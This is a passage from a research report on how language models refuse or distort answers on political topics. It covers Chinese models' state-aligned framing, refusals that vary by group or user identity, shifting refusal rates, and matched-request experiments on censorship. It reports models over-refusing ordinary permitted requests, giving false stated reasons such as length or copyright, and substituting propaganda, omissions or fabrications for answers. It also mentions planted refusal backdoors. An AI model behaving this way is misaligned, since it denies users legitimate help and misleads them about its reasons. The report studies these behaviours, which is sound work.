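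Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Human judges compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to the same question about China, one in Chinese and one in English. They chose the Chinese answer as more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time. Waight and colleagues then tested 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

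That comparison is only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. The pretraining experiment is stronger evidence that the text itself can change a model's answers. Tang reports that Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had tried to influence chatbots, but that they expect some to try.

This evidence concerns how favourable the answers are, while the Board's study concerns refusals. The effect of scripted news was also strongest in Chinese, and the Board asked its questions in English. The evidence therefore doesn't fully explain how controlled media could produce a refusal in English. A model may be trained on many reports of people imprisoned for criticising the Thai monarchy. Its refusal training could then teach it to decline requests associated with crime and danger, without ever mentioning Thailand. The model might refuse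 to write a flyer about the king because the request resembles those it learned to decline.

This fits Xue and colleagues' experiments, in which refusals tended to spread to similar requests. It could also explain the flyers about Erdoğan, if English-language text contains so much ordinary criticism of him that the association with prison is weaker. A taboo inherited in this way would also explain why the model's stated reasons are so confused, since there would be no policy for it to describe. This explanation is still a guess, but researchers could test it by training two copies of a model on different news about the same ruler, giving both identical refusal training with no political examples, and counting their refusals.

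### Refusals that change over time

A single audit can't show whether a refusal is new. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with AI Watchman, a system that runs the same test about every two weeks. It asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages covering 421 social issues. Because Wikipedia's tone is neutral, models are less likely to refuse because of insults or obscenity.

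Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages, GPT-5 refused 1.2%, and DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. On a group of subjects sensitive in China, DeepSeek refused about 31%, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5.

Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and about a week later GPT-4.1's reached 30%. OpenAI had announced none of these changes. Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication on 3 September, but Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they can only speculate about a connection.

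The percentages make these changes sound larger than they were. GPT-5's 20% was two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The Israel topic probably also had about ten pages, so its rise would be about four more refusals.

Dai and colleagues checked the abortion result by sending some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and failed to repeat it properly the other 12. If the model had always behaved this way, it would have been very unlikely to repeat "Abortion" in an earlier round, so its behavior on that page probably did change. GPT-4.1 also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out of 100, although the regular monitoring had never recorded a refusal of that page. Testing a page once per round can therefore miss a refusal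 that most users would get. But repeated testing is expensive, because a single round with GPT-5 cost between $150 and $210.

GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in nearly 70% of its refusals, a reason the monitoring could check directly. It gave this reason for "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", one of the longest pages, but in more than 380 cases it repeated a longer text. When Dai and colleagues shortened the pages it had refused, it repeated some but still refused others as too long. Length was probably only part of the cause. GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about American political figures, especially Joe Biden, but such pages tend to be long, so length may account for some of those refusals.

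The GPT models also sometimes cited copyright when refusing, although Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to copy its text with attribution. GPT-5 declined to repeat a page about "tech bros", saying it could not verify recent claims, yet it repeated many other pages about recent events.

### Refusals that depend on the group in the request

Al Mamun and colleagues planted refusals aimed at particular groups, but unequal treatment also appears in models that nobody is known to have poisoned. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 times when prompts involved North Koreans and 20 of 60 times when they involved Americans. Google's Gemma 3 and a Mistral model refused none of the prompts. Researchers who measure bias often remove refusals before scoring the answers, so they would miss this difference.

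Comparing groups is harder than it looks, because a test set may contain more abuse about one group than another. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless prompts and 80% of toxic ones, whichever group they mention. If half the prompts about group A are toxic and a fifth of those about group B are, the model will refuse 45% of the prompts about A and 24% of those about B, despite treating them identically. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, correct for this by giving every group C the same mixture of prompts:

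adjusted rate(C) = P(refusal | C, harmless) · P(harmless) + P(refusal | C, toxic) · P(toxic)

Here P(harmless) and P(toxic) are the shares of harmless and toxic prompts in the whole test set. If 35% of all prompts are toxic, the adjusted rate for both groups is 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.35, or 34.5%, and the false difference disappears.

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models. Among harmless prompts, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos, its two highest rates. Llama-3-8B once refused to answer a message expressing pride in being Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Correcting for an uneven mixture of prompts changed the refusal rates only slightly, by at most 1.2 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.2 for Teuken, a European model. The prompts about different groups also differed in other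 ways, so some of the remaining gap could come from their wording.

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) avoided that problem by inserting the names of 41 groups into the same 800 harmful requests, such as one for an essay on why a group should not hold important jobs. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B refused more often when the target was Mexican than when it was American, Canadian or French. They also refused requests targeting Jews and Muslims more often than those targeting Taoists, Christians or atheists. Gemini and Llama refused requests targeting transgender people more often than those targeting other men and women, but GPT-4o's refusal rate did not differ significantly by gender.

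One could defend some of this unequal protection by arguing that abuse does more harm to people who already face persecution, but writing the essay about Canadians at all is harder to defend.

### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Models may also respond to what users reveal about themselves. The first large test was Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, which used the now outdated GPT-3.5. Before each request, the researchers inserted a short biography of an invented user. They sent more than 225,000 requests and found that the model was more likely to decline to argue for a position the user probably opposed:

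| Position requested | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44% refused | 76% refused |
| Liberal | 68% refused | 40% refused |

A user's favourite American football team also affected GPT-3.5's refusals. The model tended to treat supporters of teams with conservative fans more like conservatives, although the correlation was moderate, at 0.42. Supporters of the Los Angeles Chargers got more refusals than most, whatever they requested.

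Li and colleagues also found that the model refused requests for prohibited information more often when the user was female, young or Asian-American. These results are less reliable than the political ones. The study used only five biographies for each identity, all written by ChatGPT, and refusals of these requests differed significantly even between two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group. The researchers also selected requests that the model refused inconsistently, which makes any effect of identity look larger than it would be in ordinary use.

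Newer models' refusals still vary with the user's politics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models political questions along with user biographies, and found that they declined the same question more often when the user appeared conservative. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused conservative users 25.5% of the time. The topic mattered far more, with the same model refusing 72% of the time on abortion and only 2.5% on Ukraine. In GPT-3.5, by contrast, the political effect was nearly symmetrical, with refusal rates of 56% for conservatives and 58% for liberals when the two kinds of request are averaged. The two studies used different requests, so they don't show that models have become less fair to conservatives.

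*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) identifies 706 prompts that a model completed for some stated identities and refused for others. They included unfinished sentences about anarchism, a subject on which the user's ethnicity shouldn't matter. Mixed results alone don't prove that identity was the cause, though, because models can answer a borderline prompt one day and refuse it the next, as GPT-4.1 did with the abortion pages. Stronger evidence would be the same identities being refused more often across many prompts, and the paper reports statistical tests of this.

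Identity is more relevant to some requests than to others. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) tested requests for jokes about various groups, varying who told the joke. Claude's refusal rate rose by 20 percentage points when a straight speaker joked about bisexual people, compared with requests that named only the target. Across the models, specifying a blind speaker lowered refusals by about 16 points. The paper criticizes the models for judging the person instead of the request. But a joke about blindness can mean something different when a blind person tells it, so the teller's identity is arguably part of the request, unlike the identity of someone asking about anarchism.

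## Evasion and false answers in place of refusal

A developer can replace refusals by training the model to change the subject, leave facts out or recite an approved account, so a falling refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean less suppression.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* followed four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models that process images and text. It scored refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", meaning replies that advance the Chinese government's account of a subject.

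| Model | Refusal rate | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The median reply also grew from 203 to 806 characters, so an auditor who treated short answers as a sign of censorship would have thought the models were becoming more open. Four generations are too few to establish a trend, and the models also differ in size and design. Most of the 28-point rise in official framing must have come from requests that Qwen2-VL, the oldest model, answered. Even if Qwen3.5 gave the official account in every case where Qwen2-VL had refused, that would explain only 9 of those points.

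Frank used an AI judge to score the Chinese-language answers of Qwen's text models from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda). Qwen2.5 averaged 4.33, while both Qwen3.5 models, which never refused, scored 5.

### Four substitutes for refusal

Besides deflecting, a model can answer the question but leave out important facts (omission), present a government's position as the answer (official messaging), or give false information (fabrication). The table gives invented replies to the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989?"

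| Form | Example | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection | "The square is popular with visitors. The tourist office can tell you its opening hours." | Almost anyone who compares the reply with the question |
| Omission | "Students had been protesting there for weeks, and the protests ended in early June." | Someone who already knows about the killings or checks another source |
| Official messaging | "The government took decisive action to end the turmoil and protect stability." | Someone who recognises the official wording |
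| Fabrication | "The army held a parade there to celebrate a national holiday." | Someone who knows the history or checks the claim |

One reply can combine several forms. In the study of image models, 75% of the replies with official framing replaced a sensitive description with a harmless one, such as "vocational skills education and training center" for a detention facility. About half openly endorsed the government's position, and 15% deflected. Searching for refusal phrases detected 73% of the explicit refusals but less than 5% of the replies with official framing.

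Omission and fabrication also have causes other than suppression. Every answer leaves something out, and about 85% of the replies in that study omitted or misstated at least one expected fact. The non-Chinese models did so more often than the Chinese ones. Models also invent facts about subjects they have little information about, and even GPT-4 got some of Pan and Xu's questions completely wrong. As with refusals, these failures are evidence of suppression only if they are selective. To show that a model left out a fact it could have given, an auditor must also get the model to produce that fact in some other way.

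A model that refuses some prompts can still be more informative than models that refuse none. Frank gave four small models the same sensitive prompts and had people label 32 Chinese-language replies from each. Qwen2.5 produced propaganda in 94% of its replies and a small DeepSeek-R1 in 78%, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was evasive in 59%. None of these three refused any prompts. Zhipu's GLM-4 refused 12% of the prompts, but 88% of its replies were accurate.

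### Two models that withhold the same amount

Suppose a government wants people to forget that a dam collapsed. An auditor asks each of two models 100 questions about the collapse, and a full answer to each question contains five important facts. Model A refuses 60 questions and gives all five facts in reply to the other 40. Model B answers every question but always leaves out three of the facts. Each model therefore supplies 200 of the 500 facts.

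If r is the refusal rate and m is the average share of facts missing from the answers, the share of information withheld is:

W = r + (1 − r) × m

Model A has a refusal rate of 60%, and its W is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Model B never refuses, but its W is also 0 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so both models withhold 60% of the information.

Suppose A's developer releases an update that refuses only 10% of the questions but leaves out 70% of the facts when it answers. W becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.73. The model now withholds more than before, even though its refusal rate has fallen by 50 percentage points.

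Model A's open refusals don't improve its score on W, and false statements don't worsen a model's score. A model that filled B's gaps with made-up information would get the same score and do more damage.

### The audit of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so an auditor can look for material that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles censored in China. In February and March 2025, they asked R1 in Mandarin to comment on each topic as a "social issue in China". As a baseline, they also asked about 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the US Capitol riot, leaving "in China" out of the prompt.

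For each reply, they calculated a relevance score:

relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning)

If the reasoning contains four words from the topic and the answer contains one of them, the score is 25. Qiu and colleagues distinguished two types of suppression:

- In a hard refusal, R1 produced neither reasoning nor an answer. This happened for 12 topics, or 1.9%. Four requests returned an error message and eight returned a blank reply.
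- In "semantic divergence", the reasoning addressed the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords, giving a relevance score of zero. This happened for 72 topics, or 11.1%.

Neither type occurred on the baseline topics. Counting only hard refusals would have missed 72 of the 84 cases, though some of the 72 may be ordinary refusals, because a short apology would also score zero. Most of the off-topic answers concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. They were most common on topics about the legal system, politics and history, and none occurred on science, technology or the environment.

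The relevance score is crude. An accurate answer that uses synonyms can score zero, while one that repeats the official line using the keywords can score 100. The keywords also come from the prompt, so finding them in R1's reasoning shows only that the model processed the question, not that it had information about what happened and withheld it.

Qiu and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, giving R1's reasoning to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and treating its reply as the answer R1 should have given. For topics about particular events, R1's real answers often lacked words such as "transparency" and "fact" that appeared in V3's answers. For broader topics, R1's real answers used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3's did. Both words are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

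This is suggestive, but V3 is another DeepSeek model and may suppress the same things. The words most often missing from R1's answers also included "dimension" and "core", which have no obvious political meaning, so the comparison probably picked up differences in style as well.

The baseline is too small to be strong evidence. If off-topic answers were just as common on the baseline topics, at 11.1%, the chance of seeing none in 20 attempts would still be about one in ten. Overall relevance scores were significantly lower for the sensitive topics, so the difference is probably real. But the two sets of topics differ in how well known they are, as well as in their connection with China. The baseline includes world-famous events such as the 9/11 attacks, while many of the censored articles concern local incidents.

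The results may also depend on who hosts the model. Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's own service. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers on China diverged from those of other models, but answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not.

### Aleph Alpha's benchmark

The German company Aleph Alpha published a larger test of newer models on 28 September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the test used 967 hand-picked questions on subjects sensitive in China, including Tiananmen, Taiwan and internet censorship. An automatic grader judged whether each reply was balanced, repeated the official position, evaded the question or refused it.

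Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral. The Chinese models' answers to general questions unrelated to China were mostly balanced.

A low score can come from refusals or from one-sided answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the sensitive questions, so it couldn't have scored much above a third even if every answer it did give was balanced. A model that never refused but gave the official account two-thirds of the time could get the same score, and its users would have much less warning.

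Aleph Alpha competes with the developers it tested. It sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies, and Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reports that it presented its own language model, Kolibri, only days after the benchmark. LeMagIT's *Kolibri : Aleph Alpha lance un LLM dédié aux organisations allemandes* (2026) notes that Kolibri is an open-weight model, so a customer could well be choosing between it and a Chinese model. The company therefore has an obvious interest in a large gap. But it published its method and sample replies for others to check, and Mistral, which did well in the benchmark, is also a competitor.

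Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, an American model, gave the party line in 17% of its answers. Aleph Alpha attributes this to about 3,500 of its 9.3 million training examples, which were generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models. Jarvis AI treats this as Aleph Alpha's interpretation, not an established cause. If the interpretation is right, 0.04% of the training examples was enough to pass official messaging to another developer's model without anyone intending it. Retraining Nemotron without those examples would be a good test of this explanation.

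### Official messaging about other countries

In one of Aleph Alpha's examples, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 was asked about censorship in the United States. It began with a fairly balanced description but ended by defending China's approach to the internet. CEIAS had studied this kind of spread to questions about other countries more systematically in April 2026. It put the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan to four Chinese models, first in English and later in Mandarin. The questions ranged from cuisine and geography to political opposition and the war in Ukraine.

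Claude scored each reply from 0 to 3. A relevant mention of China scored 0, and an unnecessary one scored 1. A reply scored 2 if material about China replaced much of the answer, and 3 if it barely addressed the country in question and resembled official rhetoric. In English, 551 of the 5,760 replies about countries other than Taiwan scored 2 or 3, and about 68% of those were complete diversions. For example, when asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 soon turned to China's commitment to peaceful development under the Communist Party.

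The table gives the share of replies that scored 2 or 3 on the ten most affected topics.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |

The topic mattered much more than the country or its relations with China. In English, Kimi diverted 69% of questions about political opposition, while all four models answered questions about food and geography normally. Qwen failed the question about each country's policy on Taiwan 86% of the time in English, which accounts for roughly 60% of its failures across the ten topics.

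Questions about Taiwan itself were the exception to the rule about countries. CEIAS analysed them separately and found significant official messaging in 81% of 160 replies. Even when asked about the national cuisine, Qwen began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

CEIAS tested only Chinese models, so the experiment can't show how often other models would drift in the same way. It asked each question once per language and sent the requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. The table also covers only the worst topics. Still, a model that answers a question about Australia with Communist Party slogans has plainly failed, and random variation is unlikely to explain hundreds of such replies.

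The difference between languages may come partly from the training text. In the comparisons by Waight and colleagues, American models also favoured China's government more in Chinese. Fortune (2026) reports that judges found Claude Opus's Chinese version more favourable 88.2% of the time. But the training text can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's rate hardly changed.

### Who decides what is balanced

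People agree more on what counts as a refusal than on what counts as a distortion. In the study of image models, three experts labelled 200 replies. Their agreement, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for refusals and 0.39 for state-aligned framing. Two people who labelled Frank's 128 Chinese replies agreed on every refusal but only moderately on evasion.

A judge needs a standard for which facts an answer should include and which claims deserve space. A balanced account of the Tiananmen killings, for example, doesn't give equal space to the claim that nobody died. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) explicitly defines a reply as having a "pro-China lean" if, among other things, the reply agrees with official positions or portrays the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Under that rule, a true statement about falling poverty in China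 could count as a lean. The study of image models avoids this problem by exempting replies that merely coincide with an official position and stay faithful to the documented facts.

Other standards assume an answer to a disputed question. For *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's legislature, tested 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan. A reply passes only if it acknowledges the island's sovereignty, though an official in Beijing could apply the opposite rule to the same questions. A reply fails automatically if it contains phrases such as "One China principle", so a neutral summary of both governments' claims could fail.

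Ko's results on language are also the opposite of CEIAS's. DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, which Ko suggests may reflect propaganda aimed at foreigners. Ten questions are too few to support that. Even if the model passed four questions only in Chinese and none only in English, chance would produce a result that one-sided, in either direction, one time in eight. Ko also wrote the Chinese questions in the traditional characters common in Taiwan, so the model's answers may have drawn more on Taiwanese text.

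AI judges don't remove the problem, and they can err in either direction. In the study of image models, both judges missed more than half of the replies that most of the human experts considered state-aligned. In a separate set of 96 replies, Frank's AI judge labelled 43 as evasive, but a human agreed on only 14 of them. The choice of judge can also change the size of a result. Claude's labels showed Chinese image models producing official framing 3.2 times as often as the others, while GPT-5.5's labels put the ratio at 1.6. A judge may also favour models related to it. In *attempting to quantify chinese bias in open source llms*, the model rated least biased was closely related to the judge.

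Auditors can also measure how far a model's answers differ from those of other models, rather than from a fixed standard. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* takes this approach, but acknowledges that its comparison models were mostly Western and that Asian ones might give a different result. If every comparison model omits the same fact as the audited model, the method will not detect the omission.

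A more transparent approach is to list the expected facts before testing, as the study of image models did, and to score missing facts separately from tone. Someone still has to choose the facts, but critics can dispute the list instead of a judge's impression of each reply.

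## Telling caution from suppression with matched requests

Counting refusals, deflections and missing facts shows what a model withholds, but not why. Someone who finds that a model refuses one topic more than others may conclude that its developer wanted it to. That conclusion depends on several steps:

1. The model refuses requests on one topic more often than comparable requests on others.
2. A difference in harm does not explain the refusals.
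3. Inability does not explain them, because the model could have given the help.
4. Inherited data does not explain them, meaning that the model did not simply absorb a taboo from its training text.
5. Therefore someone chose them.

Steps 1 to 3 are enough to show topic suppression, and step 4 matters only for deciding whether it was intended. The four premises are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given those before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

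### Evidence for each step

Matched requests, which are identical except for one feature, such as the country named, are the best way to show that refusals differ. Pan and Xu put the same questions to different models, so their comparison can't separate a restriction on Chinese politics from other differences between the companies. Frank came closer to matched requests by pairing each prompt about China with one about a similar event elsewhere. Prompts about Tiananmen, for example, had counterparts about Kent State University, where American troops shot student protesters in 1970. But the two events differ in scale and fame, and either difference could affect a model's reply. Changing only the name of a city in a request leaves fewer such differences.

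Requests with matched wording can still differ in how much harm they could cause. A street protest that is routine in Lyon could lead to arrests in Wuhan, so a model might refuse the request about Wuhan out of ordinary caution. One check is to vary how inflammatory the request is. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused only Frank's more aggressive prompts, such as one calling Xi Jinping a dictator, while several Chinese models also refused a neutral question about what happened at Tiananmen Square. Refusals are harder to explain as caution when a model refuses a topic regardless of how the request is worded.

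Inability is easier to test for, because an auditor can check whether the model gives the same help in another form. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's English prompts about China but refused questions in Chinese about Tiananmen and Hong Kong, so it plainly had the information. The test works less well for practical help, since a model that can plan a petition in Toronto may have little information about the rules in Chongqing, though it could still disclose that instead of refusing.

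Ruling out inherited data is the hardest step because outsiders rarely see the training text, though they can sometimes find out when a restriction entered the model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a reference model to imitate another model's internal activity on ordinary requests, then looked for requests on which the two still differed. Politically sensitive questions about China stood out in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B but only weakly in a DeepSeek model of the same size. A comparison using Meta's Llama 2 showed nothing similar, so the researchers attribute Qwen's difference to training after pretraining.

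That still doesn't show that anyone intended it, as they acknowledge. A developer could pick up another company's restrictions by accident, much as Nvidia may have picked up official messaging in Nemotron. A country gap can also appear where nobody would expect deliberate censorship. In Frank's larger test, Amazon's Nova censored Chinese subjects 38 percentage points more often than Western ones, although the other leading Western models treated the two groups about equally. Frank suggests that Nova's training data may be responsible.

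The conclusion that someone chose the refusals depends on ruling out every other explanation, so it fails if any are left out. One obvious omission is that training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also make it refuse political requests with similar wording, as in the experiments of Xue and colleagues.

### The collective-action theory of censorship

The argument for suppression is stronger if researchers can predict which requests a censor would want a model to refuse. Many accidents could make a model refuse questions about China, but fewer would make its refusals match a detailed and surprising prediction.

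*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) compared deleted and surviving social media posts within 85 topic areas. The researchers downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Posts that criticised the government, even viciously, were no more likely to disappear than others. The censors concentrated on posts that could encourage people to act together, whatever those posts said about the government.

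Liu and colleagues explain why a government might behave this way. Joining a protest is dangerous if few others turn up, so people's willingness to join depends on how many others they expect to come. Announcing a march changes those expectations. A complaint about a corrupt official may do little to organise anyone, and the government can learn from it about a problem it might want to fix. Rulers therefore have a reason to tolerate some criticism while blocking coordination, possibly even by their own supporters.

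Posts that call for action differ from other posts in many ways, so the pattern of deletions alone is imperfect evidence. In *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) therefore ran an experiment, randomly assigning texts to social media accounts and watching which texts the censors removed. PDEL, a laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, reports in a project summary of the same title that the experiment used 1,200 posts from 200 accounts on 100 sites. The researchers also interviewed confidential sources and set up their own social media site to learn how censorship works from the operator's side.

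*Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts the collective-action theory with research concluding that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The theory still offers useful predictions about language models, but a model that also refuses requests for criticism could be following a censor's wishes.

### The 216 political requests

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues published the fullest test of whether language models follow this pattern. They chose 18 policies, including a minimum wage, voter identification and rules for online speech, and varied three features of the requests about each one:

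| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Place | China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place |
| Collective-action potential | High (organising a peaceful action) or low (writing an opinion piece alone) |
| Position | For or against the government's policy |

This gives 216 political requests (18 × 3 × 2 × 2). In one, an ordinary citizen wants to organise a lawful, peaceful strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan against the Chinese government's minimum-wage policy. In the foreign version, the strike is in Lyon and Marseille and opposes the French government's policy. The fictional version uses the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale. Replacing "opposition" with "support" produces the pro-government request. In the low-potential versions, the citizen wants help researching an article for local newspapers, with no one else taking part. All the versions are about 55 words long, so length can't explain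 a difference in responses.

The fictional towns show whether a model reacts to place names in general. Another 12 requests, about apolitical activities such as a charity book drive and a blood donation day, show whether it reacts to organising in general. Each activity has one version for organisers and one for someone writing about it alone.

Ten models received each of the 228 requests in English. Four were American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four were Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6). The other two were small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

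Two AI reviewers classified every reply. A separate group of people labelled a sample of 480 replies and agreed closely with the AI reviewers. In that sample, the refusal rate by human labels was 77.3% for requests about China and 21.6% for those about foreign countries, so the main result is not an artifact of using AI reviewers.

### What the models refused

The table gives the refusal rates for the political requests. Each figure averages over the features not shown in its column.

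| Models | China | Foreign country | Fictional place | Organising | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

The Chinese models treated foreign and fictional places about the same, so they were reacting to China rather than to place names in general. Kimi, for instance, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and directed the user to official channels.

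The Chinese models also refused requests for organising more often than requests for opinion pieces, whichever side the user was on. When requests supported the government, the models refused 23.6% of those for opinion pieces and 53.7% of those for organising. When requests opposed it, the rates were 41.7% and 65.7%. On average, organising raised the refusal rate by 27.1 percentage points and opposing the government raised it by 15.0. The collective-action theory predicts the increase for government supporters, which a developer who only wanted to silence critics would have no reason to cause.

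But the theory also predicts much more tolerance of criticism than a 41.7% refusal rate reflects. The excess refusals may come from companies' incentive to refuse more than the law requires, as Liu and colleagues suggest. A filter this broad would also deprive the government of complaints it might find useful.

The averages hide large differences among the Chinese models:

| Model | China | Foreign country | Country gap (points) | Effect of organising (points) |
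|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | 38 | +49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | 79 | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | 58 | +42 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | 74 | +19 |

DeepSeek refused opinions and organising equally often, so the theory doesn't fit it. Doubao has the largest organising effect, averaging 49 points, but it refused 71 of its 72 requests about China, so organising could make almost no difference there. The average must therefore come from requests about foreign and fictional places, where the effect is more than 70 points. Liu and colleagues expected organising to matter most for requests about China, since a strike in Lyon does not threaten the Chinese government. Doubao's result looks more like a general restriction on political organising, although it refused so many requests about China that we can't tell whether organising would otherwise matter more there.

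Frequent refusal did not mean robust refusal, because the models that refused most often were not the hardest to persuade with a reworded request.

### Too few apolitical requests

Organising raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 27.1 points for political requests and 8.3 points for apolitical ones. The 18.8-point difference is an estimate of how much of the effect is specific to politics.

This estimate rests on very few refusals. The four Chinese models received 24 apolitical requests to organise and 24 to write alone. The published percentages imply that the models refused three of the first set and one of the second, so the 8.3 points come from two extra refusals.

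The 18.8-point difference is statistically significant if the test groups results by topic (p = 0.037), but not if it groups them by model (p = 0.26). The second figure matters more for generalising to other Chinese models, because four models provide little information about the rest. A few hundred apolitical requests would be easy to write and would make this control much more useful.

### Could danger to the user explain the refusals?

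The models may have refused out of concern for the user's safety rather than to suppress a topic. Political activity is more dangerous in China than in France, and organising a strike is more dangerous than writing an article. The requests describe the activity as lawful and peaceful, but Chinese police might disagree, perhaps even if it were an unauthorised march in favour of the government. Concern for the user's safety would therefore produce much the same pattern of refusals as the collective-action theory predicts.

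The best way to tell caution from suppression is to look at low-risk requests about China. For example, someone acting alone who writes an article supporting the government's minimum-wage policy is unlikely to get into trouble for it. A model whose refusals are mainly for safety should therefore help write the article.

The refusal rates set a minimum for how often the Chinese models refused to help with articles supporting the government. DeepSeek refused 65 of its 72 requests about China and answered seven. Eighteen of the 72 were for supportive articles, so even if all seven answers went to those, DeepSeek must have refused the other 11. The same calculation gives at least 17 refusals for Doubao and seven for Kimi, while Qwen could have answered all 18. Across the four models, with 18 such requests each, at least 35 of 72 were refused, or 49%.

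These refusals fit a simpler policy of keeping the model away from Chinese politics, even when a user wants to praise the government. Danger to the user doesn't explain them well, and neither does the collective-action theory, because the users aren't organising anything.

### The classification test

Perhaps the models refuse requests for opinion pieces because they misclassify them as attempts to organise people. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave the four Chinese models the same 228 requests in Chinese, but asked them only to classify each one by its collective-action potential. They worded the classification task in two ways, for 1,824 attempts in all.

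DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi classified 95.2% of the political opinion requests as not involving organising, 99.8% of the political organising requests as involving it, and every apolitical request correctly. But when asked in English to help with the requests they had classified as opinions, they refused about a fifth of the time (35% for DeepSeek, 18% for Qwen and 8% for Kimi).

Doubao, by contrast, refused even to classify 61 of the 72 examples that combined China, politics and organising, but refused only one other political example and none of the apolitical ones. The test therefore can't show whether Doubao recognises the distinction in the cases that matter most.

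The other three models can tell an article from a strike, so confusion between the two does not explain their refusals. "Correct" here means agreement with the researchers' own labels, but this is a minor problem because writing alone is clearly different from recruiting other people.

The results are much weaker evidence that someone chose the refusals. Models with ordinary over-refusal can also internally represent distinctions that don't affect their answers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a similar gap in Minerva-7B, a small language model, using pairs of risky and harmless requests. For 63.7% of the pairs, the model's answers did not distinguish the two requests. In 20 pairs it refused both for safety reasons, although its internal activity distinguished them accurately. A gap between a model's internal distinctions and its refusals is therefore common and doesn't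 require a political motive.

### The same requests in Chinese

Liu and colleagues then repeated the main experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models. Organising raised the refusal rate by 29 to 30 points, almost the same as in English, but the gap between China and foreign countries fell from 62 points to about 18.

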